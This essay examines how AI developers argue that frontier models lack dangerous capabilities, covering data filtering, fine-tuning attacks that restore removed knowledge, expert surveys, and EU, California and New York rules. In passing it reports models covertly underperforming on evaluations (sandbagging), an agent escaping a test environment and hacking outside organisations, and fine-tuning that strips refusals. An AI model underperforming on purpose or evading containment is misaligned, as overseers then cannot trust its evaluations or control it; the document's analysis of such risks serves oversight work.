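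The *compute ratio* measures how much of the ability remains. It is the fraction of normal training after which an ordinary model would predict text on the subject equally well, so a ratio of 1 means the model has lost nothing. In a first trial with children's stories, one removed topic still had a ratio of 0.61, and filtering did no better, at 0.65. Neither method can remove what a model can learn from other text, and stories on different topics presumably have so much in common that a model can learn most of what it needs from the others.

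The attack on GRAM was also weak. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens per subject, about 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, although Roland's models were smaller. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited attacker, and they expect that more data or computing would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the tests measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

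A developer using modules also has to specify which copy of the model the inability argument covers. If it deletes the virology module and publishes the remaining weights, the argument can cover the published model. If it keeps the module on its servers for vetted users, a thief who takes the full weights gets the module too.

### Narrow models

The developer of a narrow model can choose what to train it on, instead of relying on a filter to recognise everything dangerous in an enormous collection of text. In October 2026, at a parliamentary hearing with the UK AI Security Institute, the MP Sarah Edwards asked why models need training on "everything in the world". In a passage that O'Brien (2026) quotes, she suggested that models for very specific public-sector tasks would be easier to contain.

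This is clearly right for some tasks. A model trained from scratch only to sort tax forms has no knowledge of virology to remove. But a model that answers the public's questions about tax needs a broad command of language, and developers usually get this by starting from a general model. Fine-tuning that model to discuss only tax leaves the rest of its knowledge in the weights.

Roland and colleagues describe a compromise called branching, in which a developer trains one base model on filtered data and then makes a separate copy for each sensitive subject. Each copy lacks knowledge of the other sensitive subjects, but the developer has to run all of them, including those that few people use.

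Limiting a model to a narrow subject also helps only if that subject is harmless. A model that knows only virology could still be dangerous.

### Giving the model what it lacks

A model doesn't need to remember a fact that is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested their filtered models with and without a summary of the relevant paper that included the answer. The models did well when they had the summary. Models that combined filtering with circuit-breaking failed even with the summary, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the summaries together.

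OpenAI said it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Yet when Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser and stop refusing requests, it did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests. The filter may have lowered its score somewhat, but nobody has published what the model would have scored without it.

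In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that this weakness mattered little because people who can search for the material don't need the model to do it for them. O'Brien has since changed his mind. He writes that even though he knows how to code, he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He now worries that the paper was too optimistic, and considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models.

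His later view seems right. A filter is most useful when the missing material is hard to find or assemble, because an unfiltered model could save an attacker months of searching. If the material takes only a few minutes to find, a capable agent can look it up and then do the work that a person would have found difficult.

A model might also work out the missing material. A commenter on O'Brien's posts suggested that a model with no explicit knowledge of bombs could still design one from general physics and chemistry if someone described the device without naming it. Preventing that would mean removing the physics and chemistry too, or making the model worse at reasoning. The experiments that found filtering more effective in larger models don't rule this out, because they measured how well models predict text on the missing subject. A model could be bad at that and still solve problems in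 the subject when given time to reason. O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

### Why filtering helps less with hacking

Making biological and chemical weapons depends partly on specific facts and procedures, which a developer can remove from a model while leaving most of its knowledge of biology and chemistry in place. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

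Before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI tested how far hacking ability can be separated from ordinary coding ability. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its model getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

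The company then gave models three attempts at each task in an internal test of attacking recently disclosed software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

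The cuts took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, an attacker could more than make up for the cuts by trying five times instead of three. The released model is also the one that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the filtering could not affect what K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering all of the training data would be a stronger test and might do more, but the filter would still have to leave in the programming data.

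Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That is a claim about how much the model adds to what already exists. Moonshot didn't claim that the model was unable to hack.

Persuasion and AI research probably resemble hacking in this respect, since they depend on skills that models use for everything else. Covert sabotage also takes general planning ability, but knowing how developers monitor their models helps too. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research that describes effective ways for an AI system to deceive or sabotage. The overseers would have to keep that research out of the model's search results as well.

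### Evidence a safety case would need

A developer's statement that it filtered its data is not enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for personal data and explicit content but leaves detecting other individual harms for later. Few companies give even this much detail. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

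A reviewer should ask for:

- a description of what the filter removed, which stages of training it covered, and what it missed in a random sample
- the scores of the released model and of an otherwise identical model without the filter
- fine-tuning attacks at several budgets, up to what the attacker in the threat model could afford, with some facts held back as in Deeb and Roger's test
- results with search tools and relevant documents, both before and after fine-tuning
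- tasks in which the model has to work out the missing material and not just recall it
- results for a model as large and capable as the one the developer wants to release

Comparing the released model with an unfiltered one shows whether the filter had any effect, but the inability claim depends on the released model's score. Moonshot's comparison was unusually informative, and it showed that the released model still had the dangerous ability.

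Measured against this list, the *Deep Ignorance* experiment supports a narrow claim. A filtered model of that size would add little to the hazardous biological knowledge of someone who spends about $140 on fine-tuning it and doesn't give it the relevant papers. The published evidence doesn't support a similar claim about a frontier model with a web browser.

Filtering the training data could still strengthen an argument that rests on failed tests. If a model fails questions about a subject, evaluators may wonder whether it is sandbagging. Ignorance becomes a much more likely explanation if they also know that the subject was missing from its training data and that an otherwise identical model trained on the full data passes. Refusal training can't provide this reassurance, and neither can unlearning that leaves the knowledge in the weights.

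## Reaching a decision when the evidence is mixed

A developer's test results rarely all agree. A model may pass the question sets, do poorly with expert testers and score just above the pass mark on another test. Someone then has to decide whether the model is below the threshold, usually by judgement rather than calculation.

Decisions are difficult partly because of how thresholds are worded. Two careful people could read the same results and disagree about whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a scarce specialist. The tests that are easiest to score also stop being useful once models do well on all of them. Developers then rely on the judgment of a few people who know both the subject and the model.

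### The survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields. By then, Anthropic's tests gave little support to the "far from" claim. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another set it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's limit of 0.6 for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

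Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met this threshold. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the company needed to set priorities.

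METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Besides the small sample, METR found several problems:

- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and decided that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
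- One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic's summary counted this missing reply as a no.
- The survey asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which might have nudged people towards a low answer.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one-sided checking can bias a result even without pressure. Suppose four of the 16 misread the question, two in each direction. If the developer follows up on only the high answers, it corrects two of the mistakes and leaves the two that make the model look weaker.

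METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work. In its 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, yet the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, the survey would have overstated the model's ability, which is the safer error. But the survey also asked staff to guess what the model could do after three months of improvements, and METR was especially sceptical of such guesses from people who had spent little time with the model.

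Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. AI might do all the coding, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation, but METR thought it could still speed up progress enough to be dangerous. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would become automatable before fields such as weapons research.

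### A true conclusion and a supported one

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR had also measured the model's abilities itself, and the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research.

The conclusion was probably true, but the report didn't support it. Even if later evidence confirms the conclusion, the report still needed to support it.

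The difference matters most for the next model. Months of uneventful public use can't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because they come after the release. A developer that was right about one model on weak evidence may use the same method on a stronger one. According to Mowshowitz, by November METR estimated that AI had made AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

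An absence of reports is also better evidence for some claims than for others. Someone who used a model to automate a whole field of research would probably tell people about it, but a group using one to build a weapon would not.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes evidence on both sides:

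| Evidence | Result | Does it suggest the model is below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| RNA design and prediction | Matched the top human performers | No |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | Passed Anthropic's benchmark | No |
| Planning exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Teams of generalists did nearly as well as teams with specialists | Not clearly |
| Red teaming by biology experts | Median uplift score of 2 out of 4 | Yes |
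| Red teaming by three chemistry experts | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and one gave it 0 out of 4 | Yes, but they disagreed |

On the red teaming scale, a 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave the model a 4, and Anthropic based its conclusion more on this than on the automated tests, which it considers necessary but not sufficient for a decision.

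The planning exercise counts against the claim that the model can't replace specialists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the generalists' work from the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. But the exercise had only five teams, and the threshold concerns a small number of world-leading specialists, who are much harder to replace than an ordinary PhD in the right subject.

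Anthropic based its decision on the model's weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas, accepted whatever framing the user gave it, sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and produced confident estimates that turned out to be guesses. The shortage of ideas seems the most relevant, because ideas are a large part of what a world-leading specialist would bring. A team of recent PhDs could catch some of the other errors, though Anthropic says catching them can take significant expertise. Better prompts and software partly fixed these weaknesses, but the shortage of ideas remained.

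Outside reviewers who read the public evidence agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached its decision. The red teaming may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three of them covered chemical weapons. The reviewers also questioned the budget for the RNA task. Outside organisations helped to run and grade some of the tests, but Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its overall conclusion about chemical and biological risk.

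Three experts is a very small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random from everyone qualified, three scores below 4 would be compatible with up to 63% of qualified experts giving a 4, by the same formula that applies to failed attempts. If ten experts had all given scores below 4, the upper limit would be 26%.

For an inability argument, the highest credible score among the three for chemistry matters most, unless there is good reason to think the expert who gave it overrated the model. These scores shouldn't be averaged either, because an expert who gives the model a 0 may have been bad at getting help from it, and an attacker could be better.

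The reviewers' agreement is also weaker support than METR's was for Opus 4.6. METR had its own measurements and some of Anthropic's private material. These reviewers had only what Anthropic had published, so they could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence but not whether the evidence was right.

They suggested SecureBio's review of an Anthropic Risk Report as an example of better practice. They recommend that an outside assessor see all the non-public data behind the decision, get answers to follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions about the risk. This would take much less work than repeating every test, and could be quick enough to do before a major release.

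### Saying in advance what would change the answer

In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has gradually moved from formal tests to what are "largely vibe checks" for its hardest decisions. He thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly acted responsibly so far, but that the method isn't safe if a company is looking for a reason to go ahead.

Mowshowitz made a more specific complaint about the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' research plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. He agreed that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold, but asked what number would have put it above. If nobody has chosen that number, the developer can call each increase modest, however many there are.

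A developer could write down its decision rule before the red teaming starts. For example, it might decide that it can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold if even one qualified expert gives a score of 4, and that it will convene a second panel if most of the experts give a 3. These numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would have chosen them before knowing what decision they would lead to.

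A rule also has to affect the decision. Anthropic set benchmarks for the RNA and virus-shell tests, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded the virus-shell benchmark and the lower of the two RNA benchmarks, which required doing better on average than three quarters of the human participants. But because Anthropic treats these tests as insufficient, the results couldn't settle the decision. It would have been more useful to say beforehand which further results, together with these, would be enough.

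### Asking experts better questions

METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and either let people give any percentage or add an answer such as "<1% chance". Although percentages can seem falsely precise, verbal answers can hide large disagreements. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

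Experts should give their estimates privately before they discuss them, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and often the reasons for them, and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies comparing this method with ordinary discussion groups and found that Delphi groups were more accurate in five, less accurate in one and about equal in two. These results are encouraging, but most such studies use questions with known answers, and nobody can check an expert's estimate of whether a model could help to build a new weapon.

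The developer should then publish the spread of estimates. Suppose nine experts think there is a 1% chance that a model is above the threshold, and a tenth thinks the chance is 30%. The median is 1% and the average is 3.9%, so the developer could honestly report either. Readers would not learn from either number that one expert was seriously worried, or why. That expert may be confused, or may have noticed something the others missed. Anthropic did well to report that its chemistry experts disagreed, since an average would have hidden the disagreement.

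Who the experts work for also matters. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles over the program's 135 missions, so the engineers were roughly right. The managers were responsible for keeping launches on schedule, which may have made the lower figure easier to believe.

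All 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey worked for Anthropic. That was partly unavoidable, because few outsiders had used the model for research before its release. The best arrangement is probably for staff to describe what the model did and for people with no stake in the release to judge what this means.

Outside reviewers also need some independence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. It didn't veto or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, can also demand an outside audit of the company's Risk Reports. As of August, the Trust had not done so, according to The Next Web.

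### Who bears the burden of doubt

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. They couldn't prove that the rockets would fail, and their managers overruled them. All seven people aboard died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

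The same reversal can happen with an AI model. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a deceptive influence campaign, and the model scored in the range for the higher of two manipulation thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a developer in this position should treat the model as having crossed the threshold until the developer can show otherwise.

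A high score on a test of manipulating simulated people doesn't support a developer's claim that its model can't manipulate real people. Real people may be harder to manipulate, so the score doesn't prove that the model could do it, but that only makes the test inconclusive. To support the claim, the developer would need a harder test that the model failed.

Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. With Mythos 5.1, it judged, despite some doubts, that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it kept the extra restrictions on biology research that it had introduced for Mythos 5.

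The label can still matter when the safeguards on use are the same either way, because filters on what users can ask do nothing against someone who steals the weights. In February, Anthropic recommended that developers whose models cross the novel-weapons threshold also protect them well enough that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. A developer should therefore state what it will do in cases of doubt for each kind of protection, including security.

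### Whether missing warning levels bias the decision

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that thresholds like Anthropic's lead developers to conclude too readily that a model hasn't crossed them, even when everyone acts in good faith. A developer can support that conclusion by pointing to one missing or uncertain part of the process of making a weapon. Showing that the model has crossed the threshold requires evidence that it can help with the entire process, which nobody can ethically test from start to finish.

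A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose making a weapon takes eight steps and a model can help enough with all of them. If evaluators have a 90% chance of finding convincing evidence for each step, and the chances are independent, they find it for all eight only

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

of the time. A developer that insists on convincing evidence for every step would wrongly conclude that this model was below the threshold 57% of the time.

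An inability argument can still rest on a single step if that step is a real bottleneck and the model clearly can't do it. It is a mistake to argue this way when it's only uncertain whether the model can do the step. In the calculation, the model could do every step, but some of the evidence was missing.

The proposed remedy is to add warning levels based on measurements, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it. The developer would decide in advance which results trigger more protection, and would have to justify not acting when a model produced one of them. In the example, if the trigger were convincing evidence for any six of the eight steps, the dangerous model would set it off 96% of the time.

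This trigger also produces more false alarms. A model that could help with only six of the steps would set it off 53% of the time. That is acceptable if the response is to consult a second panel of experts or tighten access to a few biology tools, but withholding a model that medical researchers need could be very harmful. The first warning levels should therefore trigger mild measures, and drastic ones should require stronger evidence.

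There is little direct evidence of the bias. The argument's main example is Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5, and outsiders don't know whether that model was below the threshold. Warning levels also wouldn't remove the need for judgement, since someone has to choose the levels and could set them too high. Google's lower tier for weapons, for example, is still worded in prose.

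## Meeting what laws and codes of practice ask for

A developer that concludes its model is below a threshold now has to satisfy the law as well as its own policy. The European Union and California already have rules for the most capable models, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws sets a score at which a model becomes dangerous. Developers set their own thresholds, and the rules differ mainly in how much evidence a developer needs before it can say its model is below those thresholds.

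### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't specify what evidence would show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

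These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to run its own tests and require corrective measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

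The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

The Act may not cover every model that could do harm, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes a dispute among lawyers about whether the Act applies to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations. One of those agents had escaped from a test environment. An inability argument about a misaligned model should cover the period before release whether or not the law does.

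### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the detail. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. For companies that do sign, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signatories have to assess four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. So even a developer that relies mainly on safeguards has to say what its model still can't do. It may also struggle to make its tiers measurable if it words them like Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

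The Code also describes the weapons risk more broadly than Anthropic's threshold does. That risk includes significantly increasing the impact an attacker could achieve, which a model could do even for a team that has a specialist. A signatory therefore can't dismiss the whole risk by showing that its model doesn't replace scarce experts.

A developer may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code gives no number or formula for it. The developer has to justify the margin it chose, and the AI Office can disagree.

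The requirements for the tests themselves are more specific:

- *Elicitation.* Evaluators have to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both underelicitation and sandbagging. They have to match what the relevant attackers could do, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are likely to have.
- *Time and access.* The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about twice as long as METR had with o1. Evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower its scores.
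- *Outside evaluators.* Qualified outsiders with no financial dependence on the developer have to test the model too. If the developer looks for some and can't find any, it may go ahead without them, but has to treat their absence as an extra source of uncertainty.
- *Reporting.* The developer sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant results, an account of the elicitation, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work from each evaluation. The report also has to list foreseeable conditions under which the argument for release would stop holding.

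That last item comes close to requiring defeaters, and the whole list resembles a safety case. It covers several of the ways a failed test can mislead, but not all of them. The Code doesn't specify how likely a dangerous model should be to pass a proxy task, so a developer could follow the rules on elicitation carefully and still use a test so hard that failing it doesn't show inability.

After release, the developer must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't veto publication of their findings, as Anthropic could have done with METR's review, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

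### Similarly safe models

A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It has to show three things for the risk in question:

1. The new model doesn't create any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
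3. The developer knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

The reference model must either have completed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A model released in June 2025 can therefore qualify even if nobody has tested it to the Code's standard. There must still be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and the developer must know enough about how it works.

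This exemption saves pointless work when a model is smaller or weaker than the reference model. It is riskier when the two are about equally capable, because the comparison rests on quick tests. Several older cyber benchmarks failed to show how far Claude Mythos Preview had moved ahead, and GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on some tasks when its predecessor had not. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide margin for measurement error, which should reduce the problem of outdated benchmarks but wouldn't necessarily reveal covert underperformance.

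Small increases could also add up. If each new model scored one point more than the last and then became the next reference model, ten releases would add ten points without any outside evaluation. The Code probably doesn't allow this, since a model that has skipped part of the full assessment hasn't completed it, but it doesn't explicitly prohibit it.

### When the developer has to assess the model again

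A developer has to redo the assessment and update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument. The European Commission's examples include further training, new tools, more computing per answer, serious incidents or near misses (including those involving a similar model), and better evaluation methods. The list largely matches the events that should trigger a retest of any inability claim, but it omits falling prices.

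If the developer changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk. The pace METR measured on software tasks, which would more than triple time horizons in six months, is the pace for new models, and each of those needs an assessment before release anyway.

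### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (California Legislature, 2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before deploying a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

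SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how good the tests have to be. For example, a company's framework has to describe how the company uses outside evaluators, but the company doesn't have to use any. The company also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

SB 53 comes closest to setting a standard of evidence in its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that announced its model couldn't help make a weapon, after testing only a version that refused every question, might struggle to call that reasonable. But the rule concerns what the company says about its evidence, so a company could comply by accurately reporting that it had run only weak tests.

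New York's RAISE Act works similarly. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving courts a standard to apply to the risk itself. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and large developers will instead have to publish and follow their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

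Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department might use this power to ask for more detail about tests, but neither state's law, as written, sets a standard of evidence for inability.

There is no federal law of this kind. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the original version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and transparency reports. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, a revised FRONTIER Act and two other proposals would let the government block dangerous models. Of the other two, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would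 put government evaluators inside AI companies. If either became law, a developer would no longer be the only one judging before release whether its model was below a threshold.

### How the rules compare

| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a threshold is not met | The developer, though the AI Office can disagree | The developer | The developer |
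| What evidence it needs | State-of-the-art tests and elicitation, a justified margin and usually outside evaluators | Whatever its own framework promises | Whatever its own framework promises |
| Who checks | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | The state attorney general, with help from public reports and whistleblowers | The Department of Financial Services |
| What follows if the conclusion proves wrong | A new assessment, possibly restrictions or withdrawal, and a fine if the developer broke the Act | A penalty only if the developer broke its framework, misled people or failed to report | Much the same as in California |

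A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California.

Suppose this company has set its threshold for biology at 50 out of 100 tasks, and its new model completes 46. The last time outside evaluators tested one of the company's models, it completed six more tasks than in the company's own test, because their scaffold was better.

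Under the Code, the company would struggle to justify treating the new model as below the threshold. The company's margin has to allow for weak elicitation and past errors, and the same error this time would put the true score at 52. Even without that history, the result would be uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 56% if the tasks are a random sample of the relevant ones. The company could test the model more thoroughly, or add safeguards and argue that the risk is acceptable with them in place.

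In California, whether the company can release the model depends on what it has published. If its framework sets the threshold at 50, the company can release the model and report the score of 46. If the framework also promises a margin of ten tasks, releasing the model without the promised safeguards would break the law. A company that promises a margin is more cautious, but it takes on more legal risk with the same model and score. It could remove the margin from its framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

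Suppose the company releases the model, and three months later users with a new scaffold complete 55 tasks. In the EU, the company would have to reassess the model and might have to restrict or withdraw it. In California, the new result wouldn't by itself show that the company had broken the law, as long as its original statements were honest and reasonable. The company's framework would determine whether it had to retest. The same would probably be true under New York's law.

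### Whether the rules reward weak testing

Rules that depend on test results could strengthen companies' existing incentive to test too little, because a bad result now has legal consequences too.

The objection is strongest against the state laws. A company can comply by promising modest tests, running them and publishing the results. Publication lets outsiders criticise the tests and compare companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation that eight companies had reported with the Code's requirements. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers. But neither criticism nor whistleblowing can make a company run a better test than it promised.

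The Code regulates the testing itself. A developer that elicits less capability from a model than an attacker could breaches the Code, whatever score it reports, and random samples make it harder to hide a test that failed because of a broken tool. The Code also tells signatories to interpret each requirement in light of its purpose. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that this makes individual measures harder to game. A company couldn't easily defend a test that met the wording of a rule but provided no information about the risk.

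A lot still depends on the developer's choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Code goes part of the way by requiring signatories to keep a record of their key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request, but the public has no right to see that record.

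The AI Office can also run its own tests, which answers the objection most directly because the developer doesn't control them. But Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in its AI safety unit. Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* an open letter from November whose signatories said that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify evaluation results.

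The AI Office could change the incentive by checking only a few claims that a model is below a threshold, especially those with narrow margins, and trying to get a higher score than the developer did. A company that expected this would have a reason to find the higher score first.

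## Deciding when the argument no longer holds and what replaces it

Developers usually give up an inability argument because they find that their tests can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous, and seldom because someone has shown that it is.

In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". These arguments began to fail within months for help with biological weapons, but lasted until August 2026 for the most serious cyberattacks. Google was still making an inability argument about nuclear weapons in October.

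| Date | Developer and model | Harm | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Weapons help for people with basic scientific training | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Biology, High level | Treated it as High, as a precaution |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber, Critical level | Could not rule it out, then confirmed it in September |
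| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Biology and cyber, Critical Capability Levels | Could not rule them out |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | AI-accelerated progress | Threshold met, because of expected progress |

The developers still released all four of the named models, with extra safeguards. What changed was their reason for thinking that release was safe.

### Biological weapons in 2025

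Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 came partly from a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and Anthropic reported that people with Claude, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference.

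Earlier models had failed at writing a plan, which is much easier than carrying one out, and that failure was one of the better reasons to think they couldn't help anyone make a weapon. After the trial, Anthropic could no longer give that reason for Opus 4, though the trial didn't prove that Opus 4 could help someone make one.

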